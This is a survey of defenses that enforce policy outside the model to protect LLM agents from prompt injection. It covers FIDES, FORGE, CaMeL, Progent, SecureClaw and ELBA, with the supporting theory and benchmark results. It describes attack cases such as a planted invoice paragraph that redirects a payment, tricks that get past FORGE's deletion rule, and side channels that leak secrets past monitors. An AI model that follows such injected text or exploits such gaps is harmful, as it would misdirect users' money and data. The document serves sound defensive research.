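Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, secret, or a list of the people allowed to read it). Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

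The same rule applies to the text in a model's context. FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. In a basic agent, one untrusted email therefore makes every later tool call untrusted, much as in Biba's model.

Before each call, FIDES can enforce two policies:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted.
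- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

The confidentiality policy limits what a successful injection can leak, but it doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent. FIDES tracks direct data flows, and some information can still escape through side channels, such as the order of the agent's tool calls.

Applying the first policy to a basic agent would block nearly everything after the first untrusted email, so FIDES tries to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context. It checks each field of a tool result. If adding the field would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see the other fields, whereas CaMeL always hides its data from the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both systems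 as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails, receives a variable name in place of their text, and passes that name to the messaging tool. FIDES substitutes the text and its label just before the call. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. If one of the emails contains an injection, the colleague receives it as text, but it never reaches the planner.

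FIDES gives the planner two ways to get information from a variable. It can inspect the variable directly, but then the context takes on the variable's label, and the agent may no longer be allowed to make consequential tool calls. Or it can query a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the answer in a new variable, in a format the planner chose.

FIDES records the answer's format in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so it cannot contain an instruction. A policy can therefore let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same email. An attacker who controls that one bit can still do serious harm, for example by getting a "yes" when the question is whether a fake invoice is genuine.

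In the invoice case, the plumber's account number comes from an untrusted email and takes more than one bit to represent. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the payment until the user endorsed the account number, as under CaMeL's stricter policy.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls and one final response work whatever the data is. Passing emails along by variable name is data-independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" isn't, because the right calls depend on what is on the list. If anyone else can write to that list, the planner has to read untrusted text to do its job, and hiding the text in a variable only delays this.

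FIDES also depends on someone labeling data correctly at its source. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

### FORGE: rules about how a call came about

A call to send an email can be harmless after the agent has read a public report but dangerous after it has read a secret file and a stranger's message. Progent's rules can't easily express this difference, because the call may look the same in both cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system based on the history behind each call.

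FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks it against a policy in Datalog, a logic language originally designed for databases. In plain words, one of the policies reads:

```
deny an action
    if it sends data outside the organization
    and untrusted input may have influenced it
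    and sensitive data may have influenced it
```

Other rules define influence recursively. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the policy can track influence through a chain of any length, even across several agents. A denial overrides a permission, and a default covers actions that no rule mentions. Evaluation always ends with a definite answer, and the median check took less than a millisecond in tests. FORGE can also enforce the order of steps. In one case study, it blocked a coding agent from uploading code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

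FORGE treats everything in a model's context as something that may have influenced the next message, so taint spreads quickly. Once the plumber's email arrives, every later call is tainted. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a FORGE policy that implements FIDES's rule against consequential calls in an untrusted context. They then wrote a finer policy based on where individual arguments came from, and the agent completed almost twice as many AgentDojo tasks under it.

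Under the finer policy, FORGE allows a tainted call that sends something only if the destination appears in the user's request or in a trusted record, such as a list of known payees. Suppose the bank customer has paid Marsh Plumbing before, and its account is on that list. The assistant can pay the 480 dollars even with the planted paragraph in its context, but FORGE denies the 2,000-dollar transfer to an unknown account. If the attacker had instead changed the account number on the invoice, FORGE would deny that payment too, while CaMeL's more convenient policy would allow it. FORGE would also deny a genuine payment to a new plumber who isn't on the list. The rule covers only the destination, so it wouldn't catch an inflated payment to the right account.

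The finer policy also requires that the user asked for this kind of action, such as a deletion, and a separate rule covers its target. Only the user's request can give consent, so an email can't. The target is harder to check when the user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it. In that case, FORGE finds the largest file in the listing the agent retrieved and allows the deletion only if it targets that file.

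Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around this check. After the agent deletes the largest file and lists the folder again, the next file becomes the largest. If a search returns only a file chosen by the attacker, that file is the largest in its listing. They added a rule that denies the deletion if any listing in the context has a different largest file. A deterministic monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow an action nobody intended, and developers tend to fix these gaps one case at a time.

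People can write FORGE policies directly, or an LLM can translate them from ordinary language. The translation may be wrong, so Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. The policy is then fixed before the agent starts, so untrusted text can't change the rules, but the operator has to anticipate what users will ask for.

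### How the designs compare

| System | Who writes the policy? | What does it track? | Does a model take part in the verdict? | Must developers rebuild the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | People write general rules; a model writes and revises task rules | Tool names and arguments | No, but a model can change the rules | No |
| CaMeL | Developers set tool policies; a model writes the plan | Each value's source and permitted readers | No, but a model extracts values from untrusted text | Yes |
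| FIDES | Developers set policies and label data sources | Trust, permitted readers and answer format | No, but a model can answer questions about hidden text | Partly: they must adopt its planner |
| FORGE | Operators, with optional translation by a model | Events and what may have influenced them | No, unless the policy calls a classifier | No |

Models rarely make the final decision in these systems, but they often supply something it depends on, which may be the rule itself in Progent or the account number in CaMeL. In the invoice example, the attacker gains more from influencing either of these than from addressing instructions to the software that runs the check.

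Progent and FORGE are easier to add to an existing agent because they don't change how it reasons. Progent can run as a proxy between the agent, its model and its tools, so a user only has to change the addresses the agent connects to. FORGE wraps the functions that run tools and send web requests. Neither achieves complete mediation, because calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through Progent's proxy, and code that opens a raw network connection can bypass the functions FORGE wraps.

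### RTBAS, CaMeLoT and ToolFence

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the spread of labels by using a screener to pick out the parts of the context that matter for the next call. It hides the rest from the model, and only the selected parts contribute their labels. If those labels violate the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call. For example, a user might ask an agent to look up a recipe online and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so RTBAS would ask the user to confirm the purchase.

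One version of the screener is an LLM that judges which passages are relevant. The other is a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each passage affects the output. Zhong and colleagues calculated these scores with a small open model, even though the agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude. Between 74% and 86% of scores fell below 0.2 for data that a call didn't depend on, but so did 14% (GPT-4o) and 44% (Claude) of scores for data that it did depend on, so the two groups overlap considerably.

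RTBAS is a hybrid because its screener brings a model back into the decision, and that model may read the attacker's text. Hiding the discarded passages from the agent limits the risk. If a planted paragraph persuades the screener that it is irrelevant, the paragraph is removed along with its untrusted label. Mistakes of this kind should mostly cause the agent to lose useful information.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic to CaMeL. Temporal logic describes the order of events, for instance that an approval must come before a payment. This is meant to support static verification, which checks behavior before anything runs, and liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens. For example, a monitor that blocks every payment is safe but fails a liveness requirement that a plumber eventually gets paid.

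*ToolFence* (2026) proposes a framework for fine-grained authorization of tool-using agents. In its evaluation on existing benchmarks and simulated tools, CaMeL was much slower than defenses that only adjust prompts or filter text.

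## The theoretical case for enforcement outside the model

Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE work differently, but the case for all of them rests on the same argument:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. If a verdict depends on the attacker's text, the attacker can search for text that produces a favorable verdict.
3. A fixed check whose inputs the attacker cannot influence gives the same verdict whatever the model has read.
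4. The policy behind the check forbids the harm.

Therefore the attacker cannot cause that harm.

The conclusion depends only on the fixed check and the policy. The claims about models are reasons a developer shouldn't leave the decision to one. Better models would therefore weaken the case against in-band defenses, but they wouldn't change what a fixed check guarantees. A gap in the policy would undermine that guarantee regardless of how good the models are.

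### Measuring how well models separate instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the claim about models into something researchers can measure. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short, unrelated instruction. The separation score is

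sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

Here g(s, x + d) is the distribution of the model's outputs when the probe is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the distribution when it is among the instructions. D measures how different the two distributions are, and E averages over many tasks and probes. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would score 0.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead add a probe to the prompt and check the output for a word that shows the model answered it. In one test, the model has to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends by asking what a group of crows is called. A model that treats the paragraph as data has no reason to write "murder". The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are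 in the data, counting only those it answers when they are among its instructions. If a model answered 900 of 1,000 probes among its instructions and still answered 540 of those in the data, it would score 360/900, or 40%.

None of the models separated instructions from data well across the 9,160 tests. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. This confusion can occur without an attacker. In a simulated email client, Microsoft's Phi-3 had to summarize a message whose sender asked for a confirmation reply, and it called the tool to send one.

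These results come from 2024 models tested on harmless, single-turn prompts, so they don't prove that a model can't do better. Narisetty and colleagues cite them to support the claim that separation "cannot be enforced inside the model", which is stronger than the results justify. Their narrower claim, that in-band defenses come with no guarantee, is easier to defend, because even an excellent score would be an average over ordinary probes, and an attacker needs only one injection that works.

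A change to the architecture can improve the score. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "transfer" normally has the same embedding in the user's request as in the plumber's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software around the model decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change a token's role by typing a delimiter. The model then learns to use the difference through fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

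Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, mostly with little effect on usefulness. The average success rate of fixed injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The premise therefore describes how people currently build models, and it may become less true. But although the rotation marks which tokens are data, later layers still have to mix those tokens with the instructions, or the model couldn't read an account number. These improvements in average results also don't provide the guarantee that a monitor requires.

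### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Advocates of out-of-band defenses often draw an analogy with older security bugs. Narisetty and colleagues list three (buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting) in which software treated an attacker's data as commands. In their account, developers got these bugs under control by changing how software handled the data, not by getting better at recognizing malicious input.

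SQL, the language of most databases, is the usual example. Suppose a website finds invoices by pasting a customer's name into a command. A visitor can type a name that contains a quotation mark followed by a command of their own, and the database will run it. A parameterized query prevents this by leaving a gap for the name:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses this command first, then fills the gap with what the visitor typed. Because parsing is already finished, the database treats that text only as a value to compare with other values.

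This works because SQL, unlike English, has a grammar that lets a parser determine where a command ends and a value begins. "Please pay within 14 days" can be an instruction or information, depending on who is reading and why, and developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equally complete fix. He makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token. He concludes that there may never be a mitigation for prompt injection as complete as parameterized queries are for SQL injection.

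He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary one, but he thinks they can only limit how often an LLM gets confused and how much damage results. He recommends that designers focus on deterministic limits to what the system can do, and adds that an LLM may be a poor choice for a task where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

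The advice is sensible, but the argument from next-token prediction is weaker than it seems, because a system that predicts tokens can still learn to treat two kinds of token differently, as ASIDE partly does. The argument works best as an objection to expecting this learned distinction to be as dependable as a parser.

The SQL analogy works better for tool calls than for emails, because a tool call has a grammar, with a function name and named arguments, and an email does not. CaMeL's plan resembles a parameterized query. The planner writes the call to `send_money` before the email arrives, and the interpreter later fills in the account number as a value. Parameterized queries stop a value from becoming a command, but they don't check that the value is correct, and neither does CaMeL's plan. If an attacker supplies the wrong account number, the database will store it, and under a permissive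 policy CaMeL's interpreter will send money to it.

### Searching for text that gets through

Suppose a defense computes a verdict V(t) from a piece of text t. The attacker needs a t for which V(t) is "allow" and which also leads the agent to make the harmful call. Such a text may not exist. For example, no injected email could get past a detector that blocked every email, though that detector would be useless. So while attackers can try to optimize against a verdict, only experiments can show how often they succeed. They can try endless rewordings of an injection, and their chances tend to rise with repeated attempts.

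*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that in-band defenses that mark untrusted text, as spotlighting does, can fail in the worst case, where the attacker may choose how the model interprets what it reads. If one model leaks a secret when it reads a planted instruction, a second model that first undoes the marking and then behaves like the first will leak the same secret from the marked text. This holds for any marking that preserves the text's content.

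The proof shows that the marking provides no security by itself, not that real models behave this badly. All the protection comes from the model's tendency to respect the marking, and a proof about the marking can't establish that tendency.

Under the same framework, filtering text does work if a trusted program rewrites all untrusted content before the model sees it, and the model never treats anything the program can output as an instruction. The agent then takes exactly the steps it would have taken without the injection. Nobody knows how to guarantee this condition for free text. It is much more plausible if the program outputs only values in a fixed format, such as a date or a number, which is why CaMeL and FIDES restrict what their quarantined models can return.

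### What a fixed check guarantees

A monitor's inputs do include something that the attacker can influence, namely the proposed call. The premise about fixed checks therefore needs a more careful statement. Write the verdict as

V(P, c, L),

where P is the policy, c is the proposed call, and L stands for the labels and history that the monitor consults. By persuading the model, an attacker can change c. If P is fixed and the labels are accurate, the attacker can't change what V returns for a given call and a given history. A monitor that refuses payments to account 88-7310 refuses them whether the email invents a verification procedure, threatens a late fee or offers no excuse at all.

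The premise fails if a model writes or revises P after reading the plumber's email, as can happen in Progent. It also fails if L is wrong. For example, if someone labels an outsider's file as trusted, the monitor applies the right rule to a false label. Narisetty and colleagues complain that papers on these systems say too little about who assigns the first labels, even though everything that follows depends on them.

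Noninterference is a stronger property, and researchers can state it exactly. Let T be an agent's trusted inputs, U its untrusted inputs, and A(T, U) the protected actions it takes, such as payments. The agent satisfies noninterference if

A(T, U₁) = A(T, U₂) for every T, U₁ and U₂.

Two runs with the same trusted inputs produce the same protected actions, even if their untrusted inputs differ. The corresponding property for protecting secrets requires that an outsider see the same thing in two runs that differ only in the user's private data.

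Blocking forbidden calls doesn't by itself achieve noninterference. If the planted paragraph causes the assistant to skip the plumber's payment, the monitor has no forbidden call to block, but the attacker has still changed which payments go out.

Full noninterference, on the other hand, makes the task impossible. The amount due appears only in the email, so if an honest plumber bills 490 dollars instead of 480, the payment changes too. An agent can pay invoices from untrusted emails only if its designers allow some interference, and most of the remaining theory is about how to allow it without losing the rest of the protection.

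### The LLMbda theorem

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the most general proof so far. The proof is about LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, which the paper introduces for this purpose. An LLMbda program can send messages to a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. Once the plumber's email enters the conversation, every later reply from the model counts as untrusted.

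A program can avoid this by asking about the email in a temporary, empty conversation and keeping the email out of the main one. This reproduces the dual-LLM pattern but leaves it to the programmer to use, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build it into their architecture. Before a sensitive tool runs, its code checks the labels on its arguments.

Models give random outputs, so the theorem compares probabilities. It also has to deal with runs that never finish, for instance because a label check stops them. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a protected outcome q in two cases that differ only in their untrusted text. The theorem states that some single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, satisfies

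μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

Suppose that with an honest email the agent pays only the plumber in 90% of runs and doesn't finish the other 10%. With the planted paragraph, it pays only the plumber in 60% of runs and only the attacker in 30%. The theorem rules this out, because ω would have to be at least 0.9 for paying only the plumber and at least 0.3 for paying only the attacker, which adds up to 1.2. If the paragraph merely causes more runs to fail, so that the agent pays the plumber in 60% of runs and never pays the attacker, ω can be 0.9 and the theorem permits it. The theorem therefore allows untrusted text to stop the agent from finishing, but limits how often that text can redirect the money.

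The guarantee is looser for an agent that often fails to finish. The differences between the two sets of probabilities, added up over all outcomes, can be as large as the sum of the shares of unfinished runs in the two cases. If every run finishes in both cases, the two sets must be identical.

To prove this, Garby and colleagues imagine an artificial run that skips any computation as soon as it touches untrusted data and substitutes an empty value. This run never uses the untrusted text, so it can't depend on it. It also reaches each protected outcome at least as often as either real run does, so its probabilities can serve as ω for both. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs, and also used it to write the interpreter that runs the agents.

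The theorem covers every program in the language and makes no assumption about how well the model behaves. Even a model entirely under the attacker's control can't get past the checks. It does depend on the people who build the system:

- They have to label every data source correctly and keep a check in front of every sensitive tool.
- They have to bring all data sources inside the program, since the theorem doesn't cover open-ended interaction with outside services.
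- For the protection of actions, the program must not endorse untrusted data.

A second theorem, for programs that do use endorsement, shows that endorsing untrusted data never exposes secrets, whatever the attacker writes. But the endorsed data then counts as trusted, and the tools will act on it.

Work at this level of detail can expose flaws that testing misses. Garby and colleagues describe two in CaMeL. In the first, a program sets a variable to true and resets it only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL makes a label stricter only when an assignment runs, so if the balance is high and the reset is skipped, the variable keeps its public label. Its value still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email it to anyone. The second flaw is in the ordinary Python loop that restarts CaMeL's interpreter after a failure. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it,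 and because CaMeL doesn't track that information, repeated attempts could extract a secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed whatever the file contained. Neither attack violated the theorem, because endorsement is the one exception it allows. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but completes fewer tasks. Over 48 runs without an attack, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

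### Counting only what an injection adds

Noninterference also rejects some harmless agents. An assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability fails the test, although it is doing what the user wanted. It fails because what an outsider receives depends on the user's private calendar. Designers can write a policy that lists what the assistant may release, but they need one for every task.

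*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* takes the policy from the task itself. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending the same messages in both cases and comparing what comes back. If Leak(X) is the set of such pairs for an agent X, the real agent is relatively secure when

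Leak(real) ⊆ Leak(reference).

An injected instruction to "send your calendar" passes because the attacker could have learned as much by sending a genuine meeting request, but an injection that obtains a password reset code fails because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

The paper's main result is a proof that a monitor it calls a fence makes any fixed plan relatively secure. The fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Under a similar rule, which David C quotes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges.

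The fence theorem assumes that the planner fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives and that each injection can trigger at most one call. It also assumes that the model doesn't use a secret or the monitor's replies to decide when to obey an injection. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

In the invoice case, the monitor would remove access to `send_money` when the assistant opened the plumber's email, so the plumber would go unpaid. Relative security doesn't capture this loss because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't pay either, so designers have to measure utility separately.

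The paper also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents, supported by about 31,600 lines of formal proof. Anthropic's models helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. In some of the examples, a fixed check returns the right verdict every time and still leaks information. In one, the policy allows the agent to fetch only a single newsletter page. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's page if it is 1. The monitor correctly allows the first request and blocks the second, so anyone who can see whether a request went out learns the bit. In another, a plan sends the number 1 or 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so labels that track only data flow let them through, even when the answer depends on private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close that channel,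 which the paper leaves for future work.

The definition has some odd consequences. Suppose the agent's normal job includes telling anyone whether their guess at a PIN is correct. An attacker can then distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the entire PIN adds no new distinguishable pair and counts as secure. A stricter version of the definition, which fixes the reference agent's messages without regard to the secrets, counts this case as insecure. Removing a tool can also make the verdict worse, because the reference agent may no longer make a disclosure that had excused an injected one.

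The largest limitation for agents that handle money is that relative security covers only leaks. The definition doesn't apply to the 2,000-dollar transfer, because the transfer reveals nothing to the attacker. LLMbda's theorem does cover actions, but only until the program endorses something.

### Writing down what the user meant

The argument's final premise is that the policy forbids the harm, and no theorem about a monitor can establish that. Xiang and colleagues describe a policy as a function that takes a proposed step and the history and returns 1 if the step may go ahead. Someone has to choose the function, and the function can use only what the monitor can see.

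This sets a limit that better engineering of the monitor can't remove. Suppose the bank customer has never paid Marsh Plumbing before. In one run, the invoice shows the plumber's real account number. In another, the attacker has swapped in a different number, but the sender, the labels, the amount and the user's request are the same. The monitor has no information about either account number, so it has no basis for allowing one payment and refusing the other. It can refuse both, allow both, or ask someone who can phone the plumber. A cleverer rule over the same information would not help, but better evidence would, such as a bank service that matches account numbers to names.

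Garby and colleagues see a limit of this kind in their two successful attacks. They point out that CaMeL's designers encountered the same task in their evaluation, a payment that follows a document's instructions, and placed it outside their threat model. A user who asks an agent to do what a file says has given the file's author authority over the payment, and a label marking the file as untrusted doesn't show whether the user would regret it.

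The user's intent is often imprecise. If someone asks for a summary of all urgent emails, which emails count as urgent depends on the person and the week. Xiang and colleagues also describe a coding agent that reads a recommendation to install a package. The package looks relevant to the task, but an attacker has compromised it. People make the same mistake when they follow troubleshooting advice they find online. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a theoretically perfect model couldn't settle ambiguous cases without asking a person.

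A developer can still state many useful policies exactly. For example, a monitor can enforce "never pay an account that isn't on the payee list" against any injection. But the user actually wants the agent to never make a payment the user didn't intend, and nobody knows how to write that as a rule. An attacker who can't break the payee rule can look for a harmful payment that it allows.

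## Results on benchmarks with fixed attacks

Researchers run whole agents on benchmarks such as AgentDojo to measure how often they complete the user's task, which a theorem about a monitor can't establish. Most of these tests use injections written in advance. On them, out-of-band systems usually reduce the attack success rate to a few percent or less. The loss in utility varies far more, from a few percentage points to failure on every task in the benchmark.

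### The first scores for CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used roughly 2.8 times as many input tokens. Shi and colleagues reported that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has shorter tasks, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

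Based on these scores, near-complete protection seemed possible with little loss of utility. But both teams tested their own systems on AgentDojo, where a plan made in advance nearly always works. Later reruns by other researchers produced mostly similar results for security but different results for utility.

### SecureClaw and a rerun of both systems

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran Progent and CaMeL on all 629 of AgentDojo's security cases to compare them with their own new system. SecureClaw separately checks what the agent reads and what it does. When the assistant opens the plumber's email, a gateway outside the model keeps the original, and the assistant gets a reference number and a short summary with placeholders for account numbers and addresses. The assistant can use the placeholders in a payment request without seeing the actual values.

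A policy engine then approves or refuses that exact request. A separate program, the only one that can reach the bank, recomputes a cryptographic digest of the request before carrying it out. If the recipient has changed since the approval, the digests differ and the payment fails.

The comparison used AgentDojo's standard injection, which wraps the attacker's goal in a message presented as important. Ma and Schmid ran their main experiments on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They included three other defenses. IPIGuard builds a graph of tool calls in advance and follows it. DRIFT also plans in advance, but a model can approve departures from the plan. Faramesh checks each action against a policy outside the agent.

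| Defense | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| IPIGuard | 15.3% | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 52.8% | 59.8% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 47.7% | 60.8% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

Twenty-four attacks succeeded against Progent, 4 against SecureClaw and none against CaMeL. All four that got past SecureClaw used actions its policy allows, and three sent something to a recipient the attacker had chosen.

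Faramesh's poor result shows that moving the check outside the model achieves little if the policy is too loose. Ma and Schmid supplied the policies that Faramesh enforced, so its score depends on their rules as well as its design.

They call the Progent and CaMeL results "adapted" runs because they had to connect each system's released code to the benchmark themselves. Developers take more care with their own system than with a competitor's. A faulty connection makes the competing system complete fewer tasks. It can also make that system look safer, since an agent that can't finish the user's task often can't finish the attacker's either.

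CaMeL's 29.9% is far below the 77% that its designers reported. The model may explain part of the gap, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before it sees any data, which is hard for a small model. Ma and Schmid used GPT-4o mini in their main experiments and name no other model for this run. Stricter policies could also contribute to the gap.

Scoring can also favor one system. SecureClaw's model may write a placeholder such as "EMAIL_REF_3" where AgentDojo requires an address, so trusted code fills in the real address before the benchmark checks the result. This step is reasonable because the user would get the right outcome. In a separate set of runs, turning it off lowered SecureClaw's utility without an attack from 56.7% to 46.4%, which shows how much utility depends on fitting a system to the benchmark.

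Those extra runs also show how much results vary by chance. In a repeat with the same settings as the main experiment, SecureClaw completed 331 tasks under attack instead of 356. That 25-task drop is larger than its 19-task lead over Progent, so the two are effectively tied on utility. The 20-attack gap in security seems more reliable, since only one attack succeeded in the repeat.

### Direct injections and leaks between agents

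On ASB, none of 2,000 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, compared with 91.7% against the undefended agent, and utility under attack rose from 0.9% to 88.9%. But Ma and Schmid used ASB's direct injections, in which the attacker's text arrives in the user's request. Defenses against planted emails generally assume that the request is trustworthy. DRIFT let through 87.8% of these attacks, and IPIGuard let through 99.6%, more than the undefended agent. Both defenses plan from the user's request, so their plans may well have included the attack along with the task.

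SecureClaw's high utility comes partly from the messages it returns after a refusal. These come from a fixed set of templates and suggest, for example, that the agent save a draft and ask for approval. On a sample of 50 ASB cases, the messages raised utility from 70% to 86%, and still no attack succeeded.

A monitor that checks only outgoing actions can't stop agents from passing secrets to one another. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that covers shared memory and messages between agents, 94.0% of 496 attacked scenarios leaked data without a defense. The rate was still 94.0% with Faramesh but fell to 3.2% with SecureClaw. In a smaller test of 24 attacked cases, removing SecureClaw's check on actions caused no leaks between agents, but removing the gateway caused five.

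The gateway protects only data labeled as sensitive. Ma and Schmid simulated random labeling mistakes and counted how often a sensitive value appeared in an answer, a message or memory. This happened in 3.6% of attacked scenarios when 1% of sensitive fields were unlabeled, and in 17.1% when 20% were. Labeling non-sensitive fields as sensitive did little harm by comparison. Utility stayed near 82% when the gateway wrongly hid a fifth of them.

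### ELBA and CaMeL on recent models

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compared CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on much stronger models. An ELBA agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could do anything the developer's types don't permit. For information-flow control, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that tracks labels as the program runs.

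Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can read a result and then write more code in response. Code that reads an outsider's message drops to the outsider's level of trust, as in Biba's model. To keep its own permissions, the agent can hand the message to a subagent and receive the answer in a labeled wrapper, which the agent doesn't open. The subagent can still use tools where the labels allow it.

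The comparison covered AgentDojo's Slack environment, with 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran each system with and without its information-flow policies. Without an attack, the number of tasks completed out of 21 was:

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
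| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but the two were about equal with policies off, and for every model the 95% confidence interval for that difference included zero. So planning everything in advance does little to reduce the number of these tasks CaMeL completes. Its policies prevented it from completing between 9 and 12 of the 21 tasks, even with strong models, which supports the view that strict policies can account for much of the gap between 77% and 29.9%.

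ELBA and CaMeL also enforced different policies. Zhou and colleagues wrote ELBA's policies themselves and suggest that future benchmarks standardize policies across systems. Without that standardization, it is hard to know how much of ELBA's lead comes from its design and how much from more permissive policies. ELBA also took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again after reading data.

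The test showed no difference in security between the systems, because every model resisted all 105 attacks in every configuration, including those with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an agent with no defense, so the resistance could come from the models, from the way both systems keep untrusted text away from the main agent, or from both.

The researchers therefore removed the model's own resistance. Whenever an ELBA subagent received text containing the injection's marker, modified software deleted the subagent's real task and left only the attacker's text as its instructions. With policies off, between 16% (GPT 5.4) and 42% (Opus 4.7) of these forced injections succeeded. With policies on, none of 2,940 succeeded, a count that reflects the researchers' review of 29 runs that AgentDojo had scored wrongly. On Opus 4.7, the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed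 under these attacks from 71% to 48%.

This experiment tests the enforcement directly, regardless of how persuasive the injection is. No other experiment has come as close to the theorems' assumption that the attacker fully controls the model. However, the instructions still came from AgentDojo, so the experiment didn't include a search for harmful actions that ELBA's policies allow.

### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

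*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how defenses handle unpredictable tasks. It has 60 user tasks across shopping, GitHub and daily life environments, which are combined with 28 injection tasks to give 560 security cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

Every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from its environment. For example, the benchmark's bank asks for verification of any payment over 500 dollars and emails the user a one-time password. If the plumber's bill came to 520 dollars, the agent would have to read the bank's message, fetch the password from the inbox and return to the payment, though the user's request mentions none of these steps.

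The bank's message also looks much like the planted paragraph, which claimed that the bank required a verification transfer. To pay the plumber without losing the money, the agent has to follow the bank's message and ignore the planted one. AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions of this kind, so a defense can score well on it by treating every instruction in a tool result as an attack.

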